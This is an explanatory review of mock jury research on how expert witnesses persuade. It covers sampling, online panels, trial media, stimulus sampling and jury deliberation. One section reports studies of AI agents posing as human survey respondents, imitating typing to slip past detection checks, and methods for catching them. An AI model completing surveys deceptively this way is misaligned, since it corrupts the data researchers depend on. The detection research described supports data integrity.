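Few experts shift verdicts by anywhere near 30 percentage points. The blind expert in the malpractice trial shifted them by about 17. If an effect of that size occurred among students and not at all among jurors, an experiment with 378 people would fail to detect the difference nearly two times in three. Even with the 674 participants in Ruva and Sykes, if half were students, only a gap of about 22 points or more could be detected reliably.

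This limits what we can conclude from the 24 studies that reported no interaction. If all 26 studies had been this size, and students and jurors had truly differed by 20 points in every one, about 12 should have reported a significant interaction. Only two did, so differences that large are probably uncommon, provided that the researchers tested for interactions. If the true difference had been 10 points in every study, only about four should have reported one, and there would have been about a one-in-five chance that two or fewer did. So Bornstein overstates his case when he treats the tally as strong evidence that students and non-students respond to a trial in the same way. The tally is decent evidence against big differences, but almost no evidence against differences the size of the effect that most experts have.

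A new study could detect smaller differences at the same cost by measuring a more sensitive outcome, such as the probability of guilt, though that can shift without changing verdicts. Researchers could also pool the raw data from existing comparisons that varied expert testimony. At least two of Bornstein's 26 comparisons varied it, but in one, the community jurors watched the trial live and the students watched it on video, so any difference between the groups might have come from the video.

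### Who takes part online

Since those comparisons, much of the field has moved online. MIT Technology Review's *Pretrial Technology* (2015) described academics running jury studies on Mechanical Turk, and several newer experiments on expert persuasion recruited participants there or on similar sites. These participants are neither students nor jurors, so we cannot infer how they respond from comparisons between those two groups.

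Online workers look more like a jury pool than undergraduates do. Participants in Study 1 of Gittings and colleagues were 19 to 71 years old, and those in *The Interactive Effects of Race and Expert Testimony on Jurors’ Perceptions* were 19 to 69. Both samples averaged about 36. In one of the older comparisons that Bornstein reviews, the students averaged 20 and the other adults 45, so online workers fall roughly in between. But they are not a cross-section of the country. *The Interactive Effects* describes its racial make-up as comparable to that of the general population, but fewer than 5 per cent of its participants were Hispanic, compared with nearly a fifth of Americans.

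Many recruits also fail to qualify. *The Interactive Effects* kept 591 of 1,133 responses. Of the rest, 248 had failed attention or manipulation checks, 235 were not eligible for jury duty, 58 had quit and one had not given consent. *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like*, a study of emotion in civil trials, excluded 526 of 2,567 Mechanical Turk workers (20 per cent) for failing attention checks, a rate it describes as typical. People in a laboratory can be inattentive too. *Diverging Decisions?*, in which students and people recruited through Craigslist deliberated in person, discarded whole juries for disruption such as members falling asleep or refusing to deliberate.

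Dropping inattentive people makes the data cleaner, but it can also exaggerate an expert's influence. A manipulation check often asks whether participants noticed what the researchers varied. Suppose that an expert's doctorate raises the conviction rate by 10 points among people who notice it and has no effect on the fifth who do not. Researchers who drop that fifth will find an effect of 10 points, but the effect among jurors, who all vote, would be 8. The gap could be much wider for details that are easy to miss, such as board certification in Cain and Smith's experiment. Researchers can avoid the problem by checking attention before they introduce the expert, or by also reporting results for all participants.

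Some online participants are not who they say they are. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch, and his colleagues tested people whose Mechanical Turk accounts had a history of bad data. They showed them pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, called a brinjal in India. Among the problem accounts, 96 per cent gave the Indian name. Video interviews confirmed that these were people abroad, often with poor English, who filled in surveys for money. A jury study that relies on an American internet address and a ticked box for citizenship could let such people through, and they would struggle with a transcript about molecular biology for reasons unrelated to how jurors think.

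### Answers that come from AI

Since 2025, researchers have also had to ask whether a person produced the answer at all. That year Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that an AI agent could give coherent survey answers and imitate human typing and mouse movements. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish a person who asks a chatbot for help, an agent that completes a survey when someone gives it the link, and an agent that joins a panel and takes surveys with nobody involved. Rothschild and colleagues, two of whom have worked for or advised the recruitment platform Prolific, argue that passing one survey is very different from keeping up an account that the platform monitors.

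How often AI agents answer online surveys depends heavily on where researchers recruit. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did, including checks of typing patterns and instructions hidden in transparent text, which agents can read but people cannot see. Of the people watched in person, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five. The figure was 6 per cent on Prolific (not significantly higher), about 9 to 20 per cent on five other platforms, and 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk.

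Other estimates differ in size but agree that suspect responses are more common on Mechanical Turk than on other platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a study that flagged about 16 per cent of Mechanical Turk responses as possibly automated, compared with fewer than 1 per cent across 12 other providers. Prolific funded the study and has not released the detection tool, so Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check it. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for people who copied survey questions and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who admitted using AI. They suspected 84 per cent of 49 Mechanical Turk workers and 8 per cent of 50 people on Prolific who took the same survey. Across all three of their Prolific groups, the figure was about 3 per cent. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of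 July 2026.

Most of this evidence relies on inferring AI use from suspicious behaviour. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed it directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used the chatbot at least weekly to their 712,930 submissions on Prolific. About two-thirds of these workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1 per cent of submissions. Five per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services whose records the researchers did not have.

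Mock jury studies may be more exposed to AI use than the headline figure suggests. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, as verdict questions do, but Prolific's detector screens only open-ended text. Participants were also more likely to use AI in longer studies, and reading a trial takes longer than most surveys. Instructions not to use AI seem to carry little threat, since workers were paid for all 60 assisted submissions in which the researchers could confirm that the instructions had prohibited it. Showing part of the trial on video may help. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal experiment run on Prolific, cites a March 2026 test in which 98 per cent of Prolific participants passed a video attention check, compared with 17 per cent of AI agents.

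How contaminated answers affect results depends on what those answers are like. If 41 per cent of a sample answered without regard to the expert, a true effect of 17 points would show up as about 10, and researchers would need nearly three times as many people to detect it. Xu and Malkin's findings suggest that some contaminated answers are of this kind. Suspected AI users did worse than others on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67 per cent correct, compared with 91 per cent), although all the chatbots the researchers tried answered it correctly. Perhaps these participants used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest. If so, their verdicts would add noise to the data even though their written explanations were fluent.

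Answers can also be wrong in a consistent direction. At the end of their survey, Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Ratings were much more favorable in responses that failed the AI tests, which raised the Mechanical Turk average well above that of the people tested in person. Once the researchers removed those responses, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI help shrank a treatment effect and another in which it enlarged one.

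AI help is a particular problem for experiments that test whether credentials matter more when testimony is complex. Participants who ask a chatbot to explain a page of toxicology can then follow it. If many participants do this, the experiment could find that credentials do not matter, even if they matter a great deal to jurors, who must interpret the testimony without a chatbot.

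## Can a short written case stand in for a trial?

Gittings and colleagues presented their murder case as text, and Cain and Smith did the same with the 45 seconds of testimony in their insanity case. Written materials are normal in this field. Bornstein counted 113 simulations from 1977 to 1996, of which 55 per cent presented the trial in writing, as a summary or a transcript. Only two had participants judge a case performed by live actors.

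Bornstein concluded that simulations were, if anything, becoming less realistic. The growing share of student participants supports him, but the evidence about materials is weaker. Video became slightly less common even though the equipment got cheaper. However, the trend line explains only a fifth of the variation across nine data points, and chance alone would produce a trend at least that strong more than a fifth of the time. A safer conclusion is that the materials did not become more realistic in 20 years.

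Most simulations still use written transcripts, although other formats are spreading, according to a 2017 review by Bornstein cited by Maeder, Yamamoto and Ewanation (2023) in *Quality‑checking the new normal*. Maeder and colleagues also describe *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), a survey that asked experts on jury research how acceptable they found various study methods. These experts rated video as more acceptable than transcripts, but over 90 per cent said that transcripts met the minimum standard for publication.

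### Comparing text, tape and live trials

Bornstein found 11 experiments that presented a trial or part of one in different media. *Juror Perceptions of Trial Testimony* (Williams, Farmer and colleagues, 1975), one of the most thorough, compared live testimony, colour video, black-and-white video, audio and a transcript. Like seven of the others, it found no difference in average verdicts.

The other three found differences, but in conflicting directions. In a case about driving a stolen vehicle across state lines, mock jurors convicted more often after audio or video than after reading. Video also produced more convictions than a transcript in one murder trial. *Logic of Simulation in Jury Research* (Bermant, McGuire and colleagues, 1974) used another murder trial and found that people who heard an audiotape convicted less often than people who read a summary or transcript. It also reported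 that the most common verdict in its most realistic version differed from the real jury's. This is limited evidence against simulation, because the real trial produced only one verdict and another jury might have disagreed.

Bornstein takes the results to mean that the medium may not matter much. But if it never mattered, 11 independent tests would produce three or more false positives only about 1.5 per cent of the time. The medium probably does matter in some cases, with the direction of its effect depending on the case or on how well the actors perform it.

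Bornstein found only one interaction among the 11 studies, meaning one case in which the medium changed the effect of another variable. In a civil negligence trial, mock jurors who watched witnesses on video favoured the plaintiff more when there was one character witness than when there were two or four. When they watched someone read the same testimony aloud, the number of witnesses made no difference. Unless the interaction arose by chance, it must have come from something about the witnesses' appearance or delivery, because the words were the same.

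The 11 studies provide little evidence about experts. Bornstein identifies only one as varying expert testimony, the study mentioned earlier in which community jurors watched the trial live and students watched it on video.

### What text removes from an expert

A written case leaves out an expert's voice, eye contact and composure. These are peripheral cues, so changing the medium also changes what the experiment tests. A transcript has no real equivalent of the quivering voice that made the expert less credible in Cramer and colleagues' video.

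Two experiments by Pezdek and colleagues (2010), which Maeder and colleagues describe, show that an expert's delivery can matter a great deal when comparing written and video trials. Participants either watched or read a trial in which an expert testified about eyewitness evidence. In the first experiment, readers found the expert easier to understand, more informative and more influential than viewers did. Readers could reread the text, while viewers saw the video only once. The expert on the video also had a flat manner, so Pezdek and colleagues ran a second experiment with livelier testimony, and the differences largely disappeared.

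Pezdek and colleagues concluded that both formats are acceptable, because the medium did not interact with the other variables. That is reasonable for researchers studying whether expert testimony about eyewitnesses changes verdicts. But the disappearance of the difference between formats matters to researchers studying what makes an expert persuasive, because it suggests that a dull expert loses some persuasiveness on video that a lively one keeps. Two separate experiments cannot establish this as firmly as a single experiment that randomly assigned people to one expert or the other.

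Chaiken and Eagly found a clearer interaction in experiments on persuasion outside the courtroom. Likeable speakers were more persuasive on video than in writing, and the reverse was true of unlikeable speakers. Thoughts about the speaker predicted opinion change among viewers, while thoughts about the message predicted it among readers. In a mock trial, Heath and colleagues similarly found that a defendant's emotion affected his credibility on video but not on audiotape.

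These results suggest that written experiments understate the influence of an expert's manner. The results do not show whether written experiments overstate or understate the influence of credentials. A transcript could overstate it by presenting the expert's degree without a voice and face to draw attention away from it. But if watching people speak makes an audience think more about the speaker and less about the argument, a degree could have more influence in person.

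Maeder and colleagues compared video with text online, using the trial of a man accused of murdering a police officer. Mechanical Turk workers either watched a 40-minute video with professional actors or read its 5,680-word script, which included photographs of the actors. After exclusions, 139 people remained. The conviction rate was about 5 percentage points higher with video than with the script when the defendant was white and about 6 points lower when he was Black, but neither difference was statistically significant. The margin of error on the overall comparison is about 17 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference large enough to matter.

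Readers and viewers did differ in their impressions of the expert, a pathologist who testified about the cause of death. His combined score for credibility, likeability and influence averaged 7.54 out of 10 among readers and 6.87 among viewers, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The paper's breakdown of the ratings, which covers 102 people, suggests that viewers found him almost as credible as readers did (8.07 compared with 8.28), but that his likeability and influence fell more. Maeder and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the actor's choices, which they defend as true to how a pathologist would testify. Because only one actor played the role, it is unclear whether video lowers ratings of pathologists generally or whether the drop was due to his performance.

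The readers also paid more attention than the viewers, with 78 per cent passing all four attention and memory checks compared with 54 per cent. Maeder and colleagues suspect that some people started the video and then did something else. They excluded anyone who passed fewer than three checks, but if this removed more viewers than readers, the remaining viewers may have been unusually conscientious. A video resembles a trial more closely than a transcript does, but it may hold people's attention less well online, where, unlike in court, no judge is watching them.

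### Half an hour against several days

Even a video can be far shorter than a trial. The expert's doctorate may be one of a dozen things participants know about the case in a half-hour study, but one of thousands after days of testimony, cross-examination and argument. The issue is how much of the outcome a variable accounts for in a real trial, where everything else also has an influence. The psychologists Dillehay and Nietzel called this "applied explanatory power".

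A simple model shows how a cue could lose influence without anyone ignoring it. Suppose each juror adds up the considerations on both sides and convicts if the total is above zero. An expert's doctorate adds half a point to every juror's total. Suppose also that jurors disagree about the rest of the case and that their totals follow a bell curve. The numbers below are invented.

| Invented trial | Spread of jurors' views on the rest of the case (standard deviation) | Convict without the doctorate | Convict with it | Effect |
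|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and balanced | 1 point | 50% | 69% | +19 points |
| Long and balanced | 2 points | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Long and one-sided | 2 points | 90% | 94% | +4 points |

The expert's doctorate shifts every juror by the same half point in all three trials. It changes fewer verdicts in the long trials because fewer jurors are within half a point of the threshold between verdicts.

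Real trials may not follow this pattern. A long trial could bring jurors' views closer together by giving them more shared evidence, and the doctorate would then change more verdicts in a balanced case. One-sided cases may also be rarer in court than the table implies. MacCoun (2005), in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, points out that litigants are under great pressure to settle or plead guilty when the evidence is strongly against them, so the cases that reach a jury tend to be more balanced.

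If dilution occurs, effects should be weaker in longer or fuller trials. Kramer and Kerr (1989), in *Laboratory simulation and bias in the study of juror behavior*, were therefore right to test the strength of treatment effects, such as that of a defendant's attractiveness. Testing only whether an effect exists is less useful, because dilution can greatly shrink an effect without removing it.

Other findings that Bornstein collected give dilution little support. In one study, the rule for how many jurors must agree had the same effect whether people read a summary or watched a staged trial. In another, trying several crimes together produced the same pattern of verdicts in a summary as in a transcript. A third varied a witness's age in a 50-minute video and then in a 15-page transcript. In both, a 21-year-old was less credible than a child or an elderly person, though age did not affect verdicts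 in the video. A pooled analysis of several studies even found that jurors' authoritarian attitudes predicted their judgments of the defendant better in live trials than in less realistic ones.

None of these tests concerned an expert's credentials or manner, and a 50-minute video is far shorter than a week in court. But they make it unlikely that every effect shrinks when the materials are fuller. The studies of experts are no better guide, because they differ from each other in too many ways. Credentials had a large effect in Cooper and colleagues' one-hour video and almost none in Cain and Smith's 45 seconds of text, which is the reverse of what dilution predicts. However, the Cooper study was very small and also included an opposing expert.

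### One case, one script

When researchers use one case and one script for each version of the expert, their results may not apply to other cases or scripts. Cooper and colleagues compared one technical account of PCBs with one plain account. If the plain account happened to contain a telling phrase, researchers could mistake the phrase's effect for an effect of plain language. Stimulus sampling addresses this problem by using several cases and several scripts or actors for each condition, just as researchers recruit many participants so that the result does not depend on one person.

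Adding participants does not help. Suppose that a doctorate raises convictions by different amounts in different cases, and that these amounts have a standard deviation of *τ* percentage points. A study uses *k* cases and *N* people, splits them evenly between the two versions of the expert and across the cases, and finds conviction rates near one half. The standard error of its estimate of the average effect across all such cases, in percentage points, is then

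√(*τ*²/*k* + 10,000/*N*)

If *τ* is 8 points, an invented but plausible figure, the results are as follows.

| Design | Standard error for cases in general |
|---|---|
| 1 case, 1,000 people | 8.6 points |
| 1 case, 10,000 people | 8.1 points |
| 4 cases, 1,000 people | 5.1 points |

Increasing the sample in a single-case study from 1,000 people to 10,000 barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 1,000 across four cases cuts it by two-fifths. A researcher who ran the single-case study with 1,000 people would normally report a standard error of 3.2 points, which is correct for that case but much too small for experts in general. The three studies by Gittings and colleagues are open to this objection because they all used the same murder case.

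Nobody knows how large *τ* is for credentials, because so few studies have used more than one case. It is not always small for other variables. Maeder and colleagues describe an experiment by Sleed and colleagues that compared written and video versions of three sexual assault scenarios. Participants who read the scenario involving alcohol blamed the victim more than those who watched it, but the medium made no difference in the other two. If Sleed and colleagues had used only one scenario, they might have concluded either that text makes people blame victims more or that the medium does not matter, depending on which scenario they chose.

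### Two death sentences and the price of realism

Courts have used the gap between written materials and trials as a reason to set research aside. In *Free v. Peters* (1993), a federal appeals court considered whether confusing jury instructions had led to James Free's death sentence in Illinois. The evidence was a study by Hans Zeisel, a professor of law and sociology. He recruited people who had been summoned for jury duty in Cook County but not chosen for a trial. They read a summary of Free's case and the instructions, then answered 18 true-or-false questions about whether imaginary jurors were following the instructions. On one question, 56 per cent of answers were wrong, and 40 per cent were wrong in a second study that used the exact instructions from Free's trial.

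A lower court had ordered Illinois to resentence Free. The appeals court reversed that order in an opinion by Judge Richard Posner. An earlier decision already barred Free from relying on Zeisel's study, but Posner added that the study had two "fatal flaws". One was that participants took a written exam about a case that was imaginary to them, while real jurors spend days or weeks with a case, hear it from live speakers and discuss it before deciding. Posner accepted that the exam might still be a good simulation, but he wanted evidence, such as a comparison between people who saw a mock hearing and people who read the summary.

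The other flaw was the lack of a control group. Zeisel had not given the same test to people who read clearer instructions, so he could not tell whether the instructions or the test had caused the errors. Posner was right about this, and it is the more damaging criticism. Guessing on a true-or-false question produces 50 per cent errors, so the 56 per cent shows that people were confused, but not why.

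The second criticism generally doesn't apply to experiments on expert persuasion, because they compare participants randomly assigned to different versions of the expert. Posner's point about the setting still applies when the medium changes how people respond to the expert.

The Missouri Supreme Court was less careful in *State v. Deck* (1999), another death penalty case. A psychologist testified that jurors poorly understood the state's sentencing instructions, especially the idea of mitigating circumstances. The court discounted his study because the participants had not acted as jurors. They received hypothetical facts that differed from Deck's case, heard no witnesses, saw no physical evidence and did not deliberate. The court thought it more important that the instructions always contrasted "mitigating" with "aggravating", which it believed no reasonable person could misunderstand.

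But Deck's own jury had sent the judge a note asking for the legal definition of "mitigating". When he told them to use the ordinary meaning, they asked for a dictionary, which he refused. The court conceded that one or more jurors may have been confused. It still dismissed the study for not using real jurors, although the evidence from Deck's jury pointed the same way. The note does not prove that the jurors applied the wrong standard.

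Relying on Bornstein's review, MacCoun argues that efforts to make cases and samples more realistic have "more to do with research marketing than scientific validity". He estimates that a junior researcher could run three or four simpler experiments with the time and money needed for one that uses video, jury-pool volunteers and courthouse deliberation. He thinks funders should ask whether the marketing is worth the extra time and money.

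MacCoun's argument is strongest for questions about verdicts in general, where the comparisons of media found few differences. It is weaker for questions about experts, which those comparisons hardly covered. He sees little reason for mock and real jurors to reason differently, but he concedes that realism could easily change the size of an effect. A lawyer deciding whether a distinguished witness is worth the fee needs to know that size.

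Posner asked for a comparison that would show whether the written version was good enough, not for every study to look like a trial. Diamond has similarly recommended that researchers start with students and short written trials, then repeat important findings with more representative jurors and video.

Researchers who follow MacCoun's advice could spend the money they save on testing more cases. Four written trials, each with a different crime and a different kind of expert, would provide better evidence on whether credentials matter in general than one expensive video. To study the effect of an expert's voice or composure, researchers need recordings or live witnesses, with several actors in each role.

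## What does deliberation do to an expert's influence?

Most experiments on expert persuasion end after participants give their private judgments, without any deliberation. In 2011, Nuñez, McCrea and Culhane argued that this omission threatens the validity of jury research more than the use of student samples does. They considered the evidence that students differ from other mock jurors inconsistent at best, and suspected that some basic findings would have been different if researchers had studied deliberating juries instead of individual jurors. They also asked whether the choice between students and community members might matter more when participants deliberate.

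Deliberation could change an expert's influence in two ways. A group has to turn many opinions into one verdict, which can enlarge or shrink the expert's effect even if nobody learns anything from the discussion. Discussion can also change jurors' opinions. Arithmetic can explain much of how groups combine opinions, but only experiments can show how discussion affects those opinions.

### From twelve opinions to one verdict

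Suppose that 12 jurors form their opinions independently, that the majority view becomes the verdict, and that a six–six split goes either way with equal probability. If each juror has a probability *p* of favouring the expert's side, that side wins with probability

Σ<sub>*k* = 7 to 12</sub> C(12, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>12 − *k*</sup> + ½ C(12, 6) *p*<sup>6</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>6</sup>

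where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of 12. The table shows what happens when a cue such as a doctorate raises each juror's probability by 10 percentage points.

| Each juror favours the expert's side | The jury does, without the cue | The jury does, with the cue | Effect on the jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, rising to 20% | under 0.1% | 1% | +1 point |
| 30%, rising to 40% | 8% | 25% | +17 points |
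| 50%, rising to 60% | 50% | 75% | +25 points |
| 70%, rising to 80% | 92% | 99% | +7 points |

In the evenly balanced case, the cue sways about one extra juror in 12, which is often enough to tip the majority. When only a tenth of jurors favour the expert's side, it also sways about one extra juror, but this raises the average number of supporters from 1.2 to 2.4, far short of the seven needed for a majority. The same effect on individual jurors can therefore more than double or almost vanish after deliberation.

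For small effects, this rule enlarges the cue's influence when between about 29 and 71 per cent of jurors would favour the expert's side without the cue, and shrinks it outside that range. If cases were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent support, the average effect on juries would equal the average effect on jurors. But as MacCoun pointed out, one-sided cases tend to settle or end in guilty pleas, so enlargement should be more common in court.

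Majority rule can magnify the small effects found in individual experiments. In the murder case used by Gittings and colleagues, a clearer expert might raise the share of jurors voting to convict from 50 to about 53 per cent. Under majority rule, the share of juries convicting would then rise from 50 to about 58 per cent, a difference that might well matter to a prosecutor.

### How close real juries come to majority rule

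Juries usually reach the verdict that the majority favoured in the first vote, even though most American criminal juries have to be unanimous. In the 1960s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and worked out how each jury had first voted. The side with the initial majority won more than 90 per cent of the time. In *Jury Decision Making* (2001), Devine, Clayton and colleagues reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, real and mock, and described the link between the initial majority and the verdict as one of the most robust findings in the field.

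The figure depends on jurors' memories, and it includes lopsided first votes that would rarely be reversed. A seven–five majority presumably loses more often than a ten–two majority. This weakens the model for closely divided juries, where it predicts that a cue has the largest effect.

Majorities also seem more likely to prevail when they favour acquittal. Devine and colleagues summarise one experiment in which two-thirds majorities for acquittal prevailed much more often than two-thirds majorities for conviction. Suppose that a jury convicts only if at least eight of its 12 members initially favour conviction, and otherwise acquits. If a cue such as the prosecution expert's doctorate raises individual support for conviction from 50 to 60 per cent, the jury's chance of convicting still rises by about 25 points, from 19 to 44 per cent. But if the prosecution's case is weak and the cue raises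 support from 30 to 40 per cent, the chance rises by only 5 points, compared with 17 under simple majority rule.

The model also gives every juror equal influence. Salerno, Peter-Hagene and Sanchez write that research going back to the 1950s suggests jurors of higher social status take a larger part in deliberation. Their own study found the effect stated in its title, *Expressing Anger Increases Male Jurors' Influence, but Decreases Female Jurors' Influence*. If a few members dominate, a large jury behaves more like a small one. When three jurors decide by majority, raising individual support for one side from 50 to 60 per cent increases that side's chance of winning by only 15 points, compared with 25 for 12 jurors.

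### Two experts, 32 juries

In the model, jurors only count votes, but real jurors also argue. Salerno and colleagues recorded mock jurors discussing two opposing experts in an adapted version of Cooper and colleagues' PCB case. The plaintiff's expert presented a study linking PCBs to cancer in rats, and the company's expert presented one that found no link.

One of these studies was much stronger than the other. It had a control group, exposed the rats to PCBs in a realistic way, and was published after peer review. The weak study had none of these merits. The researchers varied which side had the strong study and which actor played which expert. They also gave the experts similar credentials, fees and histories of testifying, so that jurors could not use these cues to identify the stronger study. They called a verdict "scientifically accurate" if it agreed with the strong study.

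The 192 participants were undergraduates who had scored in the top or bottom third on the need for cognition questionnaire. The researchers formed 32 juries of six, aiming for three high scorers and three low scorers in each. Lawyers attacked both experts over peripheral matters, namely their qualifications, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. For half of the juries, the cross-examination also exposed the flaws in the weak study. Participants voted privately, deliberated until they were unanimous or ran out of time, and voted privately again.

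Salerno and colleagues combined each private vote with the participant's confidence in it to score accuracy on a 22-point scale. They report that participants were more accurate when the cross-examination had exposed the flaws, and that discussion then made them more accurate still, regardless of their need for cognition. When the cross-examination had covered only peripheral matters, participants low in need for cognition became less accurate during discussion (*p* = .058), while those high in it did not.

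The paper's averages do not fit this account well. Accuracy rose by about 1.2 points during discussion after either kind of cross-examination, so it is not obvious that discussion helped only those who had heard about the flaws.

The ratings of the experts are more informative. Before deliberation, participants who heard the flaws exposed rated the strong expert's credibility at 4.52 out of 6 and the weak expert's at 4.45. Afterwards, the ratings were 5.07 and 3.52. In the other juries, the weak expert began 0.24 points ahead and finished 0.40 behind. Without deliberation, the experiment would have suggested that participants could barely tell the experts apart, even after a lawyer explained the flaws in one of the studies. Salerno and colleagues think this may be why some earlier experiments without deliberation found cross-examination ineffective.

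In the transcripts, the juries made 1,642 comments about the experts, of which 80 per cent concerned the substance of their testimony and 14 per cent concerned peripheral matters. Only 71 comments, about 4 per cent, were about credentials. This is some reassurance that juries do not simply defer to the expert with the better CV, but the two CVs in this trial were similar, so the juries had little to discuss about them.

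Thirteen of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. Surprisingly, juries were more likely to do so when a larger share of their comments about the experts concerned peripheral matters. Peripheral talk helped when it came from members who already favoured the stronger science, and only in juries that had heard the flaws exposed. Other jurors also rated these members as more persuasive when they used more peripheral points.

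Salerno and colleagues attribute this to the mix of people on a jury. A juror who notices that a study lacked a control group still has to persuade others who do not understand the point or do not care about it. Telling them that the expert earns his living from companies may work better. If so, credentials and fees can influence a verdict even when the juror who brings them up was persuaded by something else. An experiment that only measured how those cues affected private opinions would not detect this influence.

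The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fragile. The link between peripheral talk and accurate verdicts has a *p* value of .048, but the reported 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero. Jurors were not assigned to mention credentials, so the talk may have been a sign of agreement within a jury rather than its cause. Participants rated each other's persuasiveness after deliberating, when they knew which side had won. The coders did not record which expert a peripheral comment was about or whether it was favourable. The finding about individual members rests on only 16 juries, because all six members of a jury share one verdict.

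Two of the results are also hard to reconcile unless many jurors privately rejected the verdict they had just agreed to. After deliberation, private votes averaged about 17 on the 22-point scale, well towards the accurate side. Yet 19 juries failed to agree on the accurate verdict, and since about a fifth of all juries reached no agreement, roughly 13 must have agreed on the wrong one. The claim that peripheral talk helps needs to be replicated with more juries before anyone relies on it.

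### The mitochondrial DNA trial

A larger experiment tested whether discussion helps jurors understand an expert. For *Science in the Jury Box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007) recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware but were not needed that day. They formed 60 juries of eight and watched a 70-minute video of a bank robbery trial, featuring a real judge and practising lawyers. The robber had left two hairs in the hood of a sweatshirt, and their mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. Mitochondrial DNA comes only from the mother, so everyone in the same maternal line shares it.

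The experts agreed that the samples matched, but disagreed about how much the match proved. The prosecution's expert calculated that only six white men in the town could have left the hairs. The defence expert put the number at 57 by including near matches, because some people carry more than one version of their mitochondrial DNA (heteroplasmy) and the FBI does not exclude a suspect whose DNA differs from a sample at a single point.

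Participants answered eight questions about the evidence before and after deliberating. Their average score rose from 5.6 to 5.8, or from 70 to about 73 per cent. Scores improved on only some of the questions.

| Statement or question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| The test compares about 600 base pairs (true) | 58% | 69% |
| A match means the same sequence in both samples (true) | 59% | 67% |
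| Mitochondrial DNA comes from both parents (false) | 84% | 89% |
| Mitochondria lie inside the cell nucleus (false) | 70% | 67% |
| The evidence is completely irrelevant because many others could be the source (false) | 51% | 51% |

The last statement, which was the defence lawyer's argument, is a serious error. Even on the defence expert's figures, the match reduced the number of white men in town who could have left the hairs from about 29,000 to 57. That is far from conclusive, but it is strong evidence when combined with a facial scar and a sudden supply of cash. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) reports that 40 per cent of participants agreed with the lawyer's argument that the DNA evidence was worthless.

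After discussion, participants were more certain that the defendant was the robber. Their mean estimate of the probability rose from 69 to 75 per cent, and the median from 80 to 90 per cent. A sceptic could conclude that discussion raised their confidence without much improving their judgement.

Hans later gave a more favourable reading, noting that participants with less formal education, who understood less at first, gained the most from deliberating. In her view, the main benefit of deliberation is that jurors who understand the science can help those who do not, and the small average gain hides this. She describes something similar in recorded deliberations by real juries in Arizona.

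The transcripts offer some support for both readings. The researchers had given the defendant a half-brother with the same father, as a false lead for anyone who forgot that mitochondrial DNA comes from the mother. Nearly every jury discussed him, and in most of these discussions jurors pointed out that he was outside the maternal line. But jurors also passed on mistakes. The prosecutor had wrongly argued that heteroplasmy was irrelevant because the defendant did not have it. Jurors in several groups, including one who called the condition "this hemoglobin or something", repeated this argument to murmurs of agreement.

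The evidence on average comprehension fits the sceptical reading better. A gain of 0.2 questions out of eight is statistically significant but small, and discussion may not have caused it. Participants had already seen the questions once, and no comparison group spent the same time thinking alone. The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) reports that five-sixths of the juries also had an aid, such as permission to take notes, a checklist or a notebook containing the experts' slides. Less educated participants also had more room to improve than people who already had most of the answers right.

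The 40 per cent figure probably overstates how many verdicts rested on the error. Kaye and colleagues found that jurors rarely said outright that the match was worthless. More often, they argued that other men with matching DNA left a reasonable doubt, which is defensible. Greater certainty may also have been justified. Participants who understood the DNA evidence better gave higher probabilities of guilt, and discussion may have helped people combine it with the other evidence. The researchers had made the rest of the case ambiguous, so there is no correct probability to compare the estimates with.

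A prosecution expert can make jurors more certain of a defendant's guilt without securing a conviction. Before deliberating, 48 per cent of participants favoured conviction, 34 per cent favoured acquittal and the rest were unsure. But only a third of the juries convicted, while 43 per cent acquitted and the others could not agree. This fits the earlier evidence that deliberation favours acquittal. About half of the participants who voted to acquit in the final vote still thought there was at least a 70 per cent chance that the defendant was the robber.

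### When gender matters only after discussion

Deliberation seems to have made mock jurors more responsive to a superficial cue, the expert's gender, in *Jurors' Responses to Expert Witness Testimony* (McKimmie, Newton and colleagues, 2004). The study tested whether experts have more influence when their gender matches the subject of the case. According to Salerno and colleagues, the expert's gender affected mock jurors only after they had deliberated. The Jury Expert's *Women as Expert Witnesses* (2014) describes the pattern in this line of research, in which men were more persuasive in a case about a stereotypically masculine field such as construction, and women in one about a feminine field such as cosmetics.

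A researcher who had asked only for private opinions would therefore have concluded that the expert's gender made no difference. Nuñez, McCrea and Culhane were worried about this kind of mistake. The finding also conflicts with the idea that a group will correct its members' stereotypes.

Discussion may have amplified the bias rather than created it. Stereotypes may have influenced private opinions too slightly for the study to detect, and that influence may then have grown as members moved towards the majority. As with the comparisons of students and jurors, only a test of the interaction can show whether the effect changed. The deliberation also differed greatly from a real jury's. Salerno and colleagues note that groups had only five minutes and did not have to reach a unanimous verdict.

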